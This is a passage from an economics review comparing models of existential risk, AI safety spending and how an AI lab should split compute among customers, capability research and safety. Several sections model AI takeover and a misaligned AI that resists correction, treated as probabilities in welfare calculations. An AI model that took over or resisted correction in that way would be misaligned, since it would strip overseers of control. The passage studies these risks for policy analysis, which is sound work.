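Stopping is eventually fatal in this model because the hazard remains. A world that stays forever at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. Speeding up helps only if it leads to a safer state, and the model without policy gives no reason to think that it does.

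The reason comes from a planner who can trade consumption for safety. If A is the most that people could consume with current technology and x is the fraction they do consume, consumption is C = Ax, and 1 − x is the safety share of income. It includes output that people forgo because of bans as well as money spent. The hazard is

hazard = k × A^a × x^b = k × C^a × x^(b−a)

The hazard therefore rises with consumption and falls as the safety share rises. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume b is larger than a, which means a society could always become safer by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety. They also assume b is above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns.

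While people are poor, even the first unit of safety costs more than it is worth, so the planner spends nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the planner chooses x so that

C^(1−θ) = b × hazard × V

where V is the value of humanity's future. The left side measures what a small proportional increase in consumption is worth, and the right side measures the harm from the danger it adds. With θ above 1, utility has an upper limit, so V levels off. The left side keeps shrinking as consumption grows, so the hazard has to shrink with it. At θ = 1.5, for example, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the hazard.

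Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with θ = 1.5, a = 1, b = 2 and technology growing at 2 percent a year. In the long run, consumption grows at 0.8 percent a year and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. A century after the planner starts to spend on safety, more than 70 percent of income goes to safety. With a hazard of 0.1 percent today and safety spending that starts in about 25 years, humanity has roughly a 65 percent chance of long-run survival.

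A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years of danger. But it brings the most dangerous years closer, so on the same figures the chance of catastrophe in the next 25 years rises from about 3.2 to 3.7 percent. A planner with a 25-year horizon would oppose the leap, while one who counts the whole future would welcome it.

### When faster growth does not lower risk

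In the models above, danger comes from being at a given level of technology. It can also come from the advance to that level, called step risk or transition risk, if each new technology is an experiment that might go wrong. Jones's 2016 paper includes a simple version, the "Russian roulette" model, in which each advance carries its own chance of catastrophe. Running the same experiments faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before the later ones reduces it. With θ above 1, Jones's planner eventually stops.

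Faster growth makes step risk worse if experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once. The next table uses invented figures to combine this kind of step risk with state risk. State risk is 0.1 percent a year. Step risk is 0.025 percent a year when technology grows at 2 percent a year, and it quadruples each time the growth rate doubles.

| Growth of technology | Years for technology to double | State risk over those years | Step risk over those years | Total |
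|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 | 3.5% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| 4% a year | 17 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 8% a year | 9 | 0.9% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 20% a year | 3.5 | 0.3% | 8.7% | 9.0% |

The safest growth rate here is 4 percent. The general pattern matches a passage from the newer text, quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM. When step risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the safest rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add in the abstract of the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to this rate, beyond which it raises both. 2PM concludes that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger, which goes well beyond what the model shows. No one can tell from the model whether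 growth of 20 or 30 percent a year from AI would be too fast without measuring the step risk.

With a good safety policy, faster development lowers total risk in more cases, because a planner who faces more simultaneous experiments gives up more consumption to make them safe. Suppose step risk rises with the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Without policy, a brief acceleration lowers total risk only if ζ is below 1. Once the planner has started spending on safety, the limit rises to 1 + b/(θ − 1), which is 5 at the values used in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result assumes one safety measure can cover many experiments. That is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases but not for protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

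Faster progress can also fail to help if it is uneven. The argument applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up, including safety technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops to zero. Accelerating AI alone could easily be uneven in this way, if stronger models arrive sooner but methods for controlling them do not.

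If the curvature parameter θ is 1 or less, the total hazard over time is infinite even under the best policy, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If θ is below 1, faster growth can also make catastrophe come sooner.

The weakest assumption is probably that governments respond well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from the best. They also don't oppose regulation. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, so their result doesn't support fast growth without strict rules.

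### Comparing a future with AI to one without

A planner may also face a single choice between two futures, one with ordinary growth and one with rapid growth and a chance of extinction, as in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). The highest tolerable extinction risk is the one at which the two futures have equal expected welfare.

Suppose that growth would rise from 1.75 to 20 percent a year, that the discount rate ρ is 2 percent, and that consumption starts at ten times the subsistence level. If AI causes extinction, it does so at once. Utility is

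u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

with C measured in multiples of subsistence, so that life at subsistence is worth zero, the same as death. At θ = 2 this becomes 1 − 1/C. Utility is 0.9 today and can never exceed 1. With starting consumption C₀ and growth rate g, the discounted sum of utility over all future years is

W = 1/ρ − 1/(C₀(ρ + g))

Without AI, W is 50 − 0.1/0.0375 = 47.3. With AI and no extinction, it is 50 − 0.1/0.22 = 49.5. The planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 1 − 47.3/49.5, or about 4.5 percent.

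At θ = 1, utility is the logarithm of C, and the sum is

W = ln(C₀)/ρ + g/ρ²

This gives 158.9 without AI and 615.1 with it, so the highest tolerable risk is about 74 percent.

At θ = 2, people would have most of the welfare that any amount of wealth could provide even without AI. At θ = 1, welfare rises without limit as consumption grows, and the calculation includes all future years. More than a third of the value of the AI future comes after the first century, when people would consume over 480 million times as much as today. It is hard to believe that the model describes anyone's welfare at that level of consumption, or that growth could continue for so long.

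Jones finds one important reason to accept more risk even when θ is high. The newsletter post *AI acceleration*, which summarizes his paper, explains that if AI helped people live longer, this benefit would directly offset the danger of extinction. Both change the number of years people live. A second century of good life can also be worth as much as the first, which is not true of a second fortune.

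Suppose that, in the example, half of the 2 percent discount rate reflects each person's yearly risk of dying, and that AI halves that risk. The discount rate then falls to 1.5 percent in the future with AI. At θ = 2, the highest tolerable risk of extinction rises from 4.5 to about 28 percent. If AI lengthened lives but did not speed up growth, the highest tolerable risk would be about 26 percent.

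The value of cures depends on whose welfare the planner counts. People alive today gain a great deal from them, but a planner who cares only about the average welfare of whoever is alive at each date places no value on one person living longer instead of being replaced by another.

### Growiec and Prettner's limits on risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, revised in April) studies a wider range of futures. It considers AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people and takes over the main decisions in society. This AI may be misaligned from the start, or it may start with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, in which case extinction comes later.

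They write the probability of doom as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned and p₄ the chance that it can't be corrected. If all four are 50 percent, doom has a probability of 19 percent. The welfare calculations start at the takeover, so only p₃ and p₄ matter in them. The limits below are therefore not directly comparable with people's overall estimates of doom, which also allow for the possibility that AI never arrives or never takes over.

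The parameter grid has four values of θ (0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2), four discount rates (0.2, 1, 3 and 5 percent) and five growth rates with AI (5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent). Growth without a takeover is 1.75 percent, near the historical rate. That may be too low, since Growiec and Prettner themselves expect powerful AI under human control to speed up growth somewhat. If such AI raised growth to 4 percent, the tolerable risk in the earlier example with θ = 2 would fall from 4.5 to 2.4 percent.

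Their preferred case has θ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent. The planner should then accept a one-off risk of extinction of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage prints this as 0.0028 percent, but the results table has 0.0028 as a fraction.) The same case gives several other limits:

- If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner should accept it only if it is at least 196 years away.
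- If there is a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner should accept at most a 1.2 percent chance that the AI can't be corrected and causes extinction after 50 years.
- If the yearly hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should reject AI altogether.

The 0.28 percent depends heavily on the starting level of consumption, which gets little attention. Growiec and Prettner say they use today's consumption, measured in multiples of subsistence. Working backwards from their results gives about 47,000 times subsistence, and this figure reproduces their results at θ = 1, 1.5 and 2. It looks like a year's consumption per person in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year.

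Such a high starting level makes the gains from growth tiny compared with the value of staying alive. The next table shows the value of life it implies, and the results with Jones's figure of six years' consumption instead. The discount rate is 3 percent and growth with AI is 30 percent.

| θ | Published limit on risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if a year of life is worth six |
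|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

The limit in the preferred case rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner report that leaders of AI companies have put the probability of doom at about 10 to 25 percent, so the corrected limit falls inside that range. Their conclusion that the planner should avoid such AI unless it is almost completely safe no longer holds with a realistic value of life. The planner would still avoid it under the more pessimistic estimates, those above 16 percent.

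### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up each year, forever, to eliminate the danger. They set θ = 1 because at higher values the planner would either reject AI or give up almost everything. At θ = 1, a permanent 10 percent cut in consumption lowers utility by the same amount every year, however rich people are, so its welfare cost is easy to compare with the expected loss from extinction.

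If p₃ and p₄ are both 1 percent and an AI that can't be corrected causes extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up at least about 12 percent of consumption every year across the grid of growth and discount rates. That minimum occurs when both rates are 5 percent. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the figure is 25 percent. These results are less sensitive to the starting level of consumption. If consumption began at ten times subsistence, the two figures would be about 4 and 17 percent.

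Giving up a quarter of consumption seems less extreme in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, because people would always be only about one year behind where they would otherwise have been. Waiting a year for safer AI would set them back by a similar amount, if a year were enough to remove the risk.

These are also payments for complete safety, so they only set a ceiling on a sensible budget, as in the one-period models. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". With spending as low as they report, some increase is easy to defend, but their model doesn't include how spending affects risk, so it can't show how large the increase should be.

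### What the discount rate does

The 196-year limit and the 0.28 percent limit are nearly the same result. At a discount rate of 3 percent, welfare 196 years from now has 0.28 percent of the weight of welfare today. Certain extinction at that date therefore lowers the planner's discounted welfare about as much as a 0.28 percent chance of extinction now.

The next table returns to the example with growth of 20 percent and consumption at ten times subsistence, and changes only the discount rate.

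| Discount rate | Tolerable immediate risk, θ = 1 | Same, θ = 2 | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, θ = 1 | Same, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 89% | 0.9% | 267 years | 2,341 years |
| 2% | 74% | 4.5% | 40 years | 156 years |
| 5% | 58% | 5.5% | 21 years | 58 years |

A high discount rate favours the gamble when the danger comes late. With a rate of 5 percent and θ = 1, the planner would accept the certain extinction of humanity in 21 years in return for two decades of very fast growth. Few people would endorse that choice, which is a good reason to distrust high discount rates in models of extinction.

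When the danger is immediate, a high discount rate can instead make a planner accept less risk. This happens at θ = 1, because most of the benefits of growth also lie in the distant future. At θ = 2, people get most of those benefits early, so a high rate slightly raises the risk the planner accepts.

Without discounting, a future in which humanity survives forever has infinite value and one in which it eventually goes extinct has finite value, so no amount of growth could justify certain extinction, however late. But zero discounting does not determine how much risk of extinction to accept, because a 90 percent chance of surviving forever also has infinite expected value. As the discount rate in the example approaches zero, the tolerable immediate risk approaches zero if θ = 2 and 91 percent if θ = 1, so the choice of θ matters more when the discount rate is very low.

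The comparison also assumes that the future without AI is safe. Unless AI changes it, a constant hazard from other causes, such as nuclear war, just adds to the discount rate. AI might lower that hazard, for instance by designing vaccines, or raise it by making weapons easier to build. Growiec and Prettner expect this effect to be small compared with the danger from AI itself. But if today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, and AI removed it completely, the tolerable risk in the example would rise from 4.5 to about 9 percent at θ = 2.

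### One person's curvature and humanity's survival

Economists estimate θ from ordinary behaviour, such as how people respond to wages or spread their spending over time. Most estimates are above 1. The long-horizon models use the same number to calculate how large a risk of extinction humanity should take. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat their results with caution. Someone who likes steady spending need not be especially cautious about extinction, and it is unclear how to combine different people's attitudes.

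They suggest more general preferences that would separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. They also point out that their growth and discount rates are fixed in advance. Their planner therefore can't slow AI down for a few years, and can't change course after learning more, which is also a limitation of the one-period models.

People may also accept more risk to themselves than to humanity, since an individual can leave children behind. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a higher discount rate could represent this extra dislike of extinction. That seems wrong for late extinction, because in their results a higher rate makes the planner accept it sooner.

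Growiec and Prettner's last worry is that the choice to deploy such AI may fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks, or who feel that competition leaves them no alternative. They suggest that a θ of 1 or less partly reflects such a decision, even though most people's behaviour points to a higher value.

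## Dividing a lab's compute among customers, stronger models and safety

An AI lab faces a smaller version of the national trade-off, with chips in place of income. More compute for safety research means less for customers or for capability research, the work that makes models stronger. In July 2026, lab employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several ways to slow development. Gan then built a model around the numbers in that proposal to study which use of compute should shrink to make room for more safety research, and when.

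### The proposal behind the model

The AI Futures Project suggests setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. In its example, a lab must spend at least 70 percent on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. Its other options are a temporary pause, a ban on AI research using models less than about nine months old, and a limit, such as 1 percent a month, on each company's risk as judged by outside assessors.

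Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much work mixes the two. The proposal would therefore have labs publish the code and results of the work they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A lab that used the safety share for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise to 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

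The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also wants to move resources from automated AI research to either customer use or safety, but only once that research passes a threshold for severe risk. Both plans take compute from capability research. Gan uses a model to test whether taking it from there sacrifices less than taking it from elsewhere.

Gan's baseline also comes from the AI Futures Project. In it, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a well-run limit on risk. Catastrophe here means an irreversible AI takeover during the 18 months it takes AI to go from automating all software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If American labs halted, China would need about a year to catch up.

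These figures are inputs to the model, not results. The Project offers the 18 months and the two probabilities "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to make safe. Gan also runs the model with a lower chance of catastrophe at full speed, 25 percent.

### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Gan calls the 18 months the takeoff period and measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At full speed, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research (x), 5 percent to safety research (s) and 45 percent to customers (i). These three shares always add up to one. The lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the regulator does.

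Capability advances at the pace

pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff period because stronger models do research faster. Research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so a lab with half the compute still moves at 71 percent of the speed.

Suppose the lab halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent. Compute doubles every 6 months, so its square root doubles every 12, and the total research done by month t in a lab that keeps its 50 percent share is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. That lab finishes at month 18, when this quantity is 1.83. The slower lab does research at 71 percent of that rate, so it finishes when 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 1.83/0.71, or 2.59, which happens at month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute did not grow, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches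 the later stages.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/5%))

Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, since a lab also learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute the lab gives to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth (½ + ½ × 1.41 = 1.21). Even a lab that put all its compute into safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast as it would at 5 percent.

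Knowledge reduces the hazard of every later model:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is state risk and k(F) is step risk, and at full speed each accounts for half the danger. A slower lab spends more months exposed to state risk but takes the same steps. At the 5 percent share, a month of learning removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The number 0.086 comes from Gan's choice to treat the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause, not from a measurement. If the pause left a 30 or 50 percent chance instead, the number would be 0.117 or 0.060.

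Three-quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper by Gan, shows that a lab moving at full speed crosses that half in the last three months.

### The regulator's problem

Customers receive services worth √(quality × iK) a month, and quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period. This is the usual utility formula with a curvature θ of 0.5, well below the values of 1 or more common in national models. At this curvature, customers' last chip is worth half as much to them as their average chip.

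Gan's regulator chooses the shares over time to minimise the total hazard within the same two limits. Lost services cannot exceed what Gan calls the service budget, which is 11.5 percent in the main case, and delay cannot exceed 12 months, which represents the lead over a rival.

The simplest way to use the budget is to keep capability research at 50 percent of the lab's compute and move compute from customers to safety. Capability then arrives on schedule, and customers with a share i receive √(i/45%) of their full-speed services. A loss of 11.5 percent of those services corresponds to cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent, so the safety share can rise from 5 to 14.77 percent.

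At that share, the lab learns 36 percent faster. By completion, its extra knowledge has cut the hazard by 43 percent. The cut is smaller earlier, and the total hazard over the period falls from 1.39 to 0.86. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent.

The 51 percent in Gan's abstract comes from spending the same budget unevenly over time. The best rule Gan found starts with more than a third of the lab's compute in safety research and lowers the share in stages to 5 percent. This cuts the total hazard by about half, to 0.71, which corresponds to a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same rule again halves the hazard and leaves a 14 percent chance.

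The budget is small, worth about two months of average services during the takeoff period, or 0.37 percent of full-speed services over five years. The companion paper tests minimum shares of 25 percent of compute for safety and 7.7 percent for capability research, close to the AI Futures Project's. With those shares, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 16 percent. In Gan's units, customers would lose more than twenty times the 11.5 percent budget if they could use all of a finished lab's spare compute, mostly because the best models would arrive a year late. But two months of services is a strangely low limit on what to give up for anyone who believes the 75 percent figure.

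### Who should give up the compute

An extra chip for safety research can come from serving customers or from capability research. The direct gain in safety knowledge is the same either way, but taking the chip from capability research also slows the lab's progress on stronger models, which affects both risk and customers.

Taking chips from capability research delays each new level of capability. The lab has learned more by the time it reaches each level, but it also spends longer exposed to state risk there. In the baseline, the extra learning reduces risk by more than five times as much as the extra exposure increases it. Taking a chip from capability research therefore cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than taking one from customers.

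Gan finds that this advantage disappears if safety research produces less than about 16 percent of the knowledge assumed in the baseline. If it produced none, the companion paper's minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slowing down would leave the lab with dangerous models for longer without learning anything from the extra time.

Customers are worse off because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research releases when the takeoff period ends. The second loss depends on how much of that compute they can use. If they can use all of it at once, their share rises from 35.2 to 95 percent when the period ends. If they can't use more than they had at full speed, their share only returns to 45 percent, and they lose much less by waiting.

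The table shows the effects of giving safety one more percentage point of the lab's compute, starting from the allocation with a 14.77 percent safety share. Losses are in percent of full-speed services during the takeoff period.

| Source of the compute | Delay in completion | Cut in total hazard | Cost to customers | Hazard cut per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | None | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
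| Capability research, if customers can use all the compute it releases | 0.11 months | 0.041 | 2.11% | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.11 months | 0.041 | 1.18% | 0.035 |

Customers are the better source of extra safety compute in the first case, and capability research is better in the second. The two are equally good when customers receive 63.5 percent of the compute after completion. If customers receive more than that, the extra compute should come from them, and if they receive less, some should come from capability research too.

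The comparison works only if the lab serves customers as well as it can after completion. Gan illustrates this by returning customers to a 45 percent share after completion, even though they could use more. The best rule of its kind then slows research almost to a stop halfway through, gives customers 93 percent of the compute and leaves a 38.6 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of the apparent improvement comes from assuming that customers get less compute after completion than they could use, which makes slow research look better for them.

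At the 11.5 percent budget, where the safety compute comes from matters less than when it is spent. Spending it early lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points compared with a constant share. Allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by at most another 0.9 points. With larger budgets the source matters a lot, as the next table shows for the best rules Gan found. Full speed gives 75 percent at every budget.

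| Service budget | Chance of catastrophe if only customers give up compute | If research may shrink and customers can use the compute it releases | If research may shrink and they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Each further chip taken from customers does more harm than the last, because they have fewer left. The harm from slowing capability research does not grow in the same way. Once the safety budget exceeds about 30 percent of compute, taking chips from capability research does less harm than taking them from customers, even if customers can use everything the research releases.

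### What moves the threshold

The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to several numbers that nobody knows well.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research takes 65% of compute at full speed | 97.4% |
| Capability research takes 35% of compute at full speed | 46.6% |
| Research pace is proportional to compute | 41.1% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
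| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Curvature of service value is 0.25 | 42.9% |
| Curvature of service value is 0.75 | 240% |
| Takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% | 63.5% |

If the threshold is above 95 percent, capability research is the better source of compute for safety in every case. When research already takes most of the compute, losing one percentage point slows it less, so customers lose less from the delay. When most safety learning needs no dedicated compute, extra chips add little knowledge, while a delay gives all the learning more time. The overall level of risk does not affect the threshold because it scales the benefit of both sources equally.

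Gan's baseline favours taking compute from customers when they can use what research releases, but two pieces of evidence favour taking it from capability research instead. The first is in Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan calculates that capability research becomes the better source in every case once its share of compute passes 64 percent. But the 73 percent also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

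The other evidence concerns curvature. Gan cites estimates that a 1 percent rise in the price of language-model output lowers short-run demand by just over 1 percent. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to customers, the curvature is a little below 1, not 0.5. At 0.9 the threshold would be about 60,000 percent, so any extra safety compute should come at least partly from capability research, however much compute customers could use later. Demand may respond more strongly in the long run, which would imply a lower curvature. Still, the baseline answer looks fragile, and the AI Futures Project's choice to shrink capability research looks better than the baseline suggests.

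### Why safety compute should come early

The timing of safety compute matters a lot, even if the lab changes safety's share only once. Gan finds that the best rule of this kind gives safety 25.8 percent of the lab's compute until capability has covered three-tenths of its range, which takes about 12 months, and 5 percent from then on. Customers lose as much under this rule as under a constant 14.77 percent share, but the chance of catastrophe is 52.1 percent instead of 57.7 percent.

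After those 12 months, the extra knowledge has cut all later hazard by 48 percent, and about 88 percent of the danger is still to come. With a constant share, the cut is only 31 percent at that point and reaches 43 percent only at the end, when almost none of the danger is still to come.

Customers also lose less when the lab uses compute for safety early. At the start, the lab has an eighth of the chips it will have at month 18, and each chip provides services of a tenth of the quality. One percent of the lab's compute is therefore worth about nine times as much to customers at the end as at the start. After discounting, compute growth alone lowers the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute by at least 10 percent a month, as long as no limit on the shares binds. The ratio falls faster still because quality rises and the remaining danger shrinks.

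The best rules that also cut capability research cut it mostly at the start. An early delay gives the lab more time to learn before every later level, and it prolongs exposure only to weak models. The AI Futures Project instead thinks slowing down matters most late in the takeoff period, because the risk of going too fast is greater then and each month would achieve more, since smarter AI systems could do much of the safety research.

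The disagreement is mainly about how safety research changes as models improve. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are, and that knowledge never goes out of date. Safety research would have to become at least 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff period for the best ratio of safety to customer compute to rise at any stage, and that alone might not be enough.

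*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests the same question with a 12-month pause, during which the compute for capability research goes to safety. In the baseline, pausing immediately is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. It is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value along the way, the best time to pause moves to month 9, when a pause lowers the chance by 48 points, only 3 more than an immediate pause.

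Gan's result depends more heavily on the assumption that learning responds to the share of compute that safety receives, not to the number of chips. At the start of the takeoff period, 25.8 percent of the lab's compute is fewer chips than 5 percent at the end, yet in the model the early allocation produces 64 percent more learning per month. That makes sense if the scale of safety experiments has to keep up with the latest models, but much less sense if researchers would learn the same thing from a given experiment in any year. Gan shows that if the part of learning that uses compute also grew with the square root of the lab's total compute, growth in chips would no longer favour early spending. The ratio of safety to customer compute would still fall in the baseline, because services improve and less danger remains, but it would fall more slowly.

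### Why growth models say the reverse

In the long-run growth models, safety spending rises over time, largely because when θ is above 1, giving up a fixed percentage of consumption reduces utility less as people get richer. At Gan's value of 0.5, giving up a fixed percentage of services reduces utility more as services grow, which is a reason to spend on safety early. If the curvature of AI services is close to 1, as the short-run demand estimates imply, growth in services would no longer be a reason to spend early.

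How long the danger lasts also affects when to work on safety. A planner in a growth model who spends on safety a century from now still has a long future to protect. In Gan's baseline, the danger stops at month 18, so knowledge gained in month 17 protects almost nothing. This reason for working on safety early doesn't depend on how customers value services, but it applies only if the danger stops.

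### If the danger does not end at completion

According to the companion paper, the hazard at full speed is 1.2 a month just before completion. Half of it is state risk, which comes from having such a capable model in use. The baseline sets all of this hazard to zero on the day the lab finishes, which is a hopeful assumption about a model that was dangerous the day before. Gan justifies this with an argument from the AI Futures Project that an AI which is better than top experts and still under human control can help make its successors safe.

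In Gan's test case where state risk continues after completion and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the lab's safety share is 14.5 percent during the takeoff period and 5 percent afterwards.

| State risk that continues after completion | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58% |
| A quarter | 95.6% | 84.7% |
| All | 99.98% | 99.25% |

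The threshold for taking compute from customers rises only from 63.5 to 65.8 percent if all of the state risk continues. This is because slowing research increases the knowledge available after completion by about the same proportion as it increases protection before completion. The advice on where to find the compute therefore doesn't depend on whether the state risk continues. But if even a quarter of the state risk continues, most of the predicted fall from 75 to 51 percent disappears.

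The test is harsher than it needs to be in how it divides compute after a lab finishes its capability research. Finishing frees half of the lab's compute, and Gan gives all of that to customers who can use it, while safety stays at 5 percent. If safety research instead received half of the lab's compute after completion, the 84.7 percent in the table would fall to about 74 percent, and the 99.25 percent to about 94 percent. A regulator who expected the danger to continue would surely want this, so the baseline's division makes sense only if the danger is over by then.

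### Safety research that makes models stronger

The regulator in Gan's model can see and enforce how a lab divides its compute, but a real regulator would have to verify each share. Auditors could probably check the share used for customers, because that work looks different from training. Safety research is harder to check, and even genuine safety research can make models stronger.

Gan tests this by also counting one-fifth of safety compute as capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes the same proportion in an example where devoting 25 percent of compute to safety speeds up AI development as much as devoting another 5 percent to capability research. In Gan's test, this overlap raises the chance of catastrophe from 58.1 to 58.7 percent at a 14.5 percent safety share, so the direct harm is small.

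But faster progress also brings customers better services, so the allocation uses up less of the service budget than the regulator planned. A regulator who knew about the overlap could use the difference for more safety research and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 53 percent. In this model, a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance gains more from knowing whether safety work also advances capability than from knowing how productive that work is.

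Mislabelling would do more damage than overlap. Suppose a lab took the 9.77 percentage points of compute that customers gave up for safety and secretly used them for capability research. In Gan's model, the lab would finish a month early, at month 17, without gaining any more safety knowledge per month of work, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 77 percent. The AI Futures Project's publication rule is meant to address this problem, but labs may keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant.

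### A lab with aims and a rival that reacts

The lab in Gan's model has no aims of its own, but real labs want to stay ahead, which gives them a reason to mislabel. In its registration statement, which Gan cites, Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and reports that demand for compute has exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that Anthropic values an extra chip in research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers. A lab like that would resist cuts to research more strongly than cuts to customer services, whichever cut would harm society less.

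A lab could also get around a limit on the share of compute used for research by buying more chips, since half of a doubled stock can do as much research as all of the original. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that compute grows at the same rate under every policy. A limit on the amount of research compute would prevent this, but it would allow research a smaller share of the lab's compute as the total grew.

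The rival appears only as the 12-month deadline, which does not affect the main results. Rules that take compute only from customers cause no delay. Apart from the rules that rely on the stingy finished lab, none of those Gan reports for a known safety technology delays any level of capability by more than 5.5 months. The small service budget runs out long before the 12 months end.

A real rival could make even those delays harmful. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in capability at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer, a year, to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would slow down too. A rival that relied less on American work, or sped up when it saw a chance to lead, would leave less time. Gan's deadline stays at 12 months in either case.

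## Choosing a budget when the risk and the remedy are uncertain

Jones's average of 8.1 percent of GDP comes from 10 million simulated planners, each of whom knows the true risk and how well safety spending works. A real government knows neither and must choose one budget for all the cases it can't rule out. The best single budget is usually not the average of the budgets that would be best in each case.

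### The best single budget

A planner can find the best single budget by averaging the value of the last dollar spent on safety over all the cases, and spending until that average equals the value of a dollar of consumption. Jones doesn't do this calculation, but his ranges provide the inputs for it. The simplest version fixes his horizon at ten years.

The initial risk and the removable fraction only multiply the benefit of spending, so their averages are enough. A planner who thinks the risk could equally well be anything from 0 to 2 percent should act as if it were 1 percent. Effectiveness is harder to average, because it also determines how quickly the returns to spending fall. If the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent (Jones stops at 99), the best safety share x solves

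6.1/(1 + 10x)² = 1/(1 − x)²

The left side is the average value of the last dollar spent on safety, and the right side is the value of the last dollar spent on consumption. The two sides are equal when safety spending is about 12 percent of GDP.

Jones's 8.1 percent also covers horizons from 5 to 20 years, but that explains only a small part of the difference. With the horizon fixed at ten years, the average of the separate budgets would be about 9 percent. The rest comes from the cases where the best budget is zero. These lower the average a lot but matter less to a planner who doesn't know which case is true, because unnecessary spending loses only the money spent, while each dollar withheld in a dangerous case could have bought several dollars' worth of safety.

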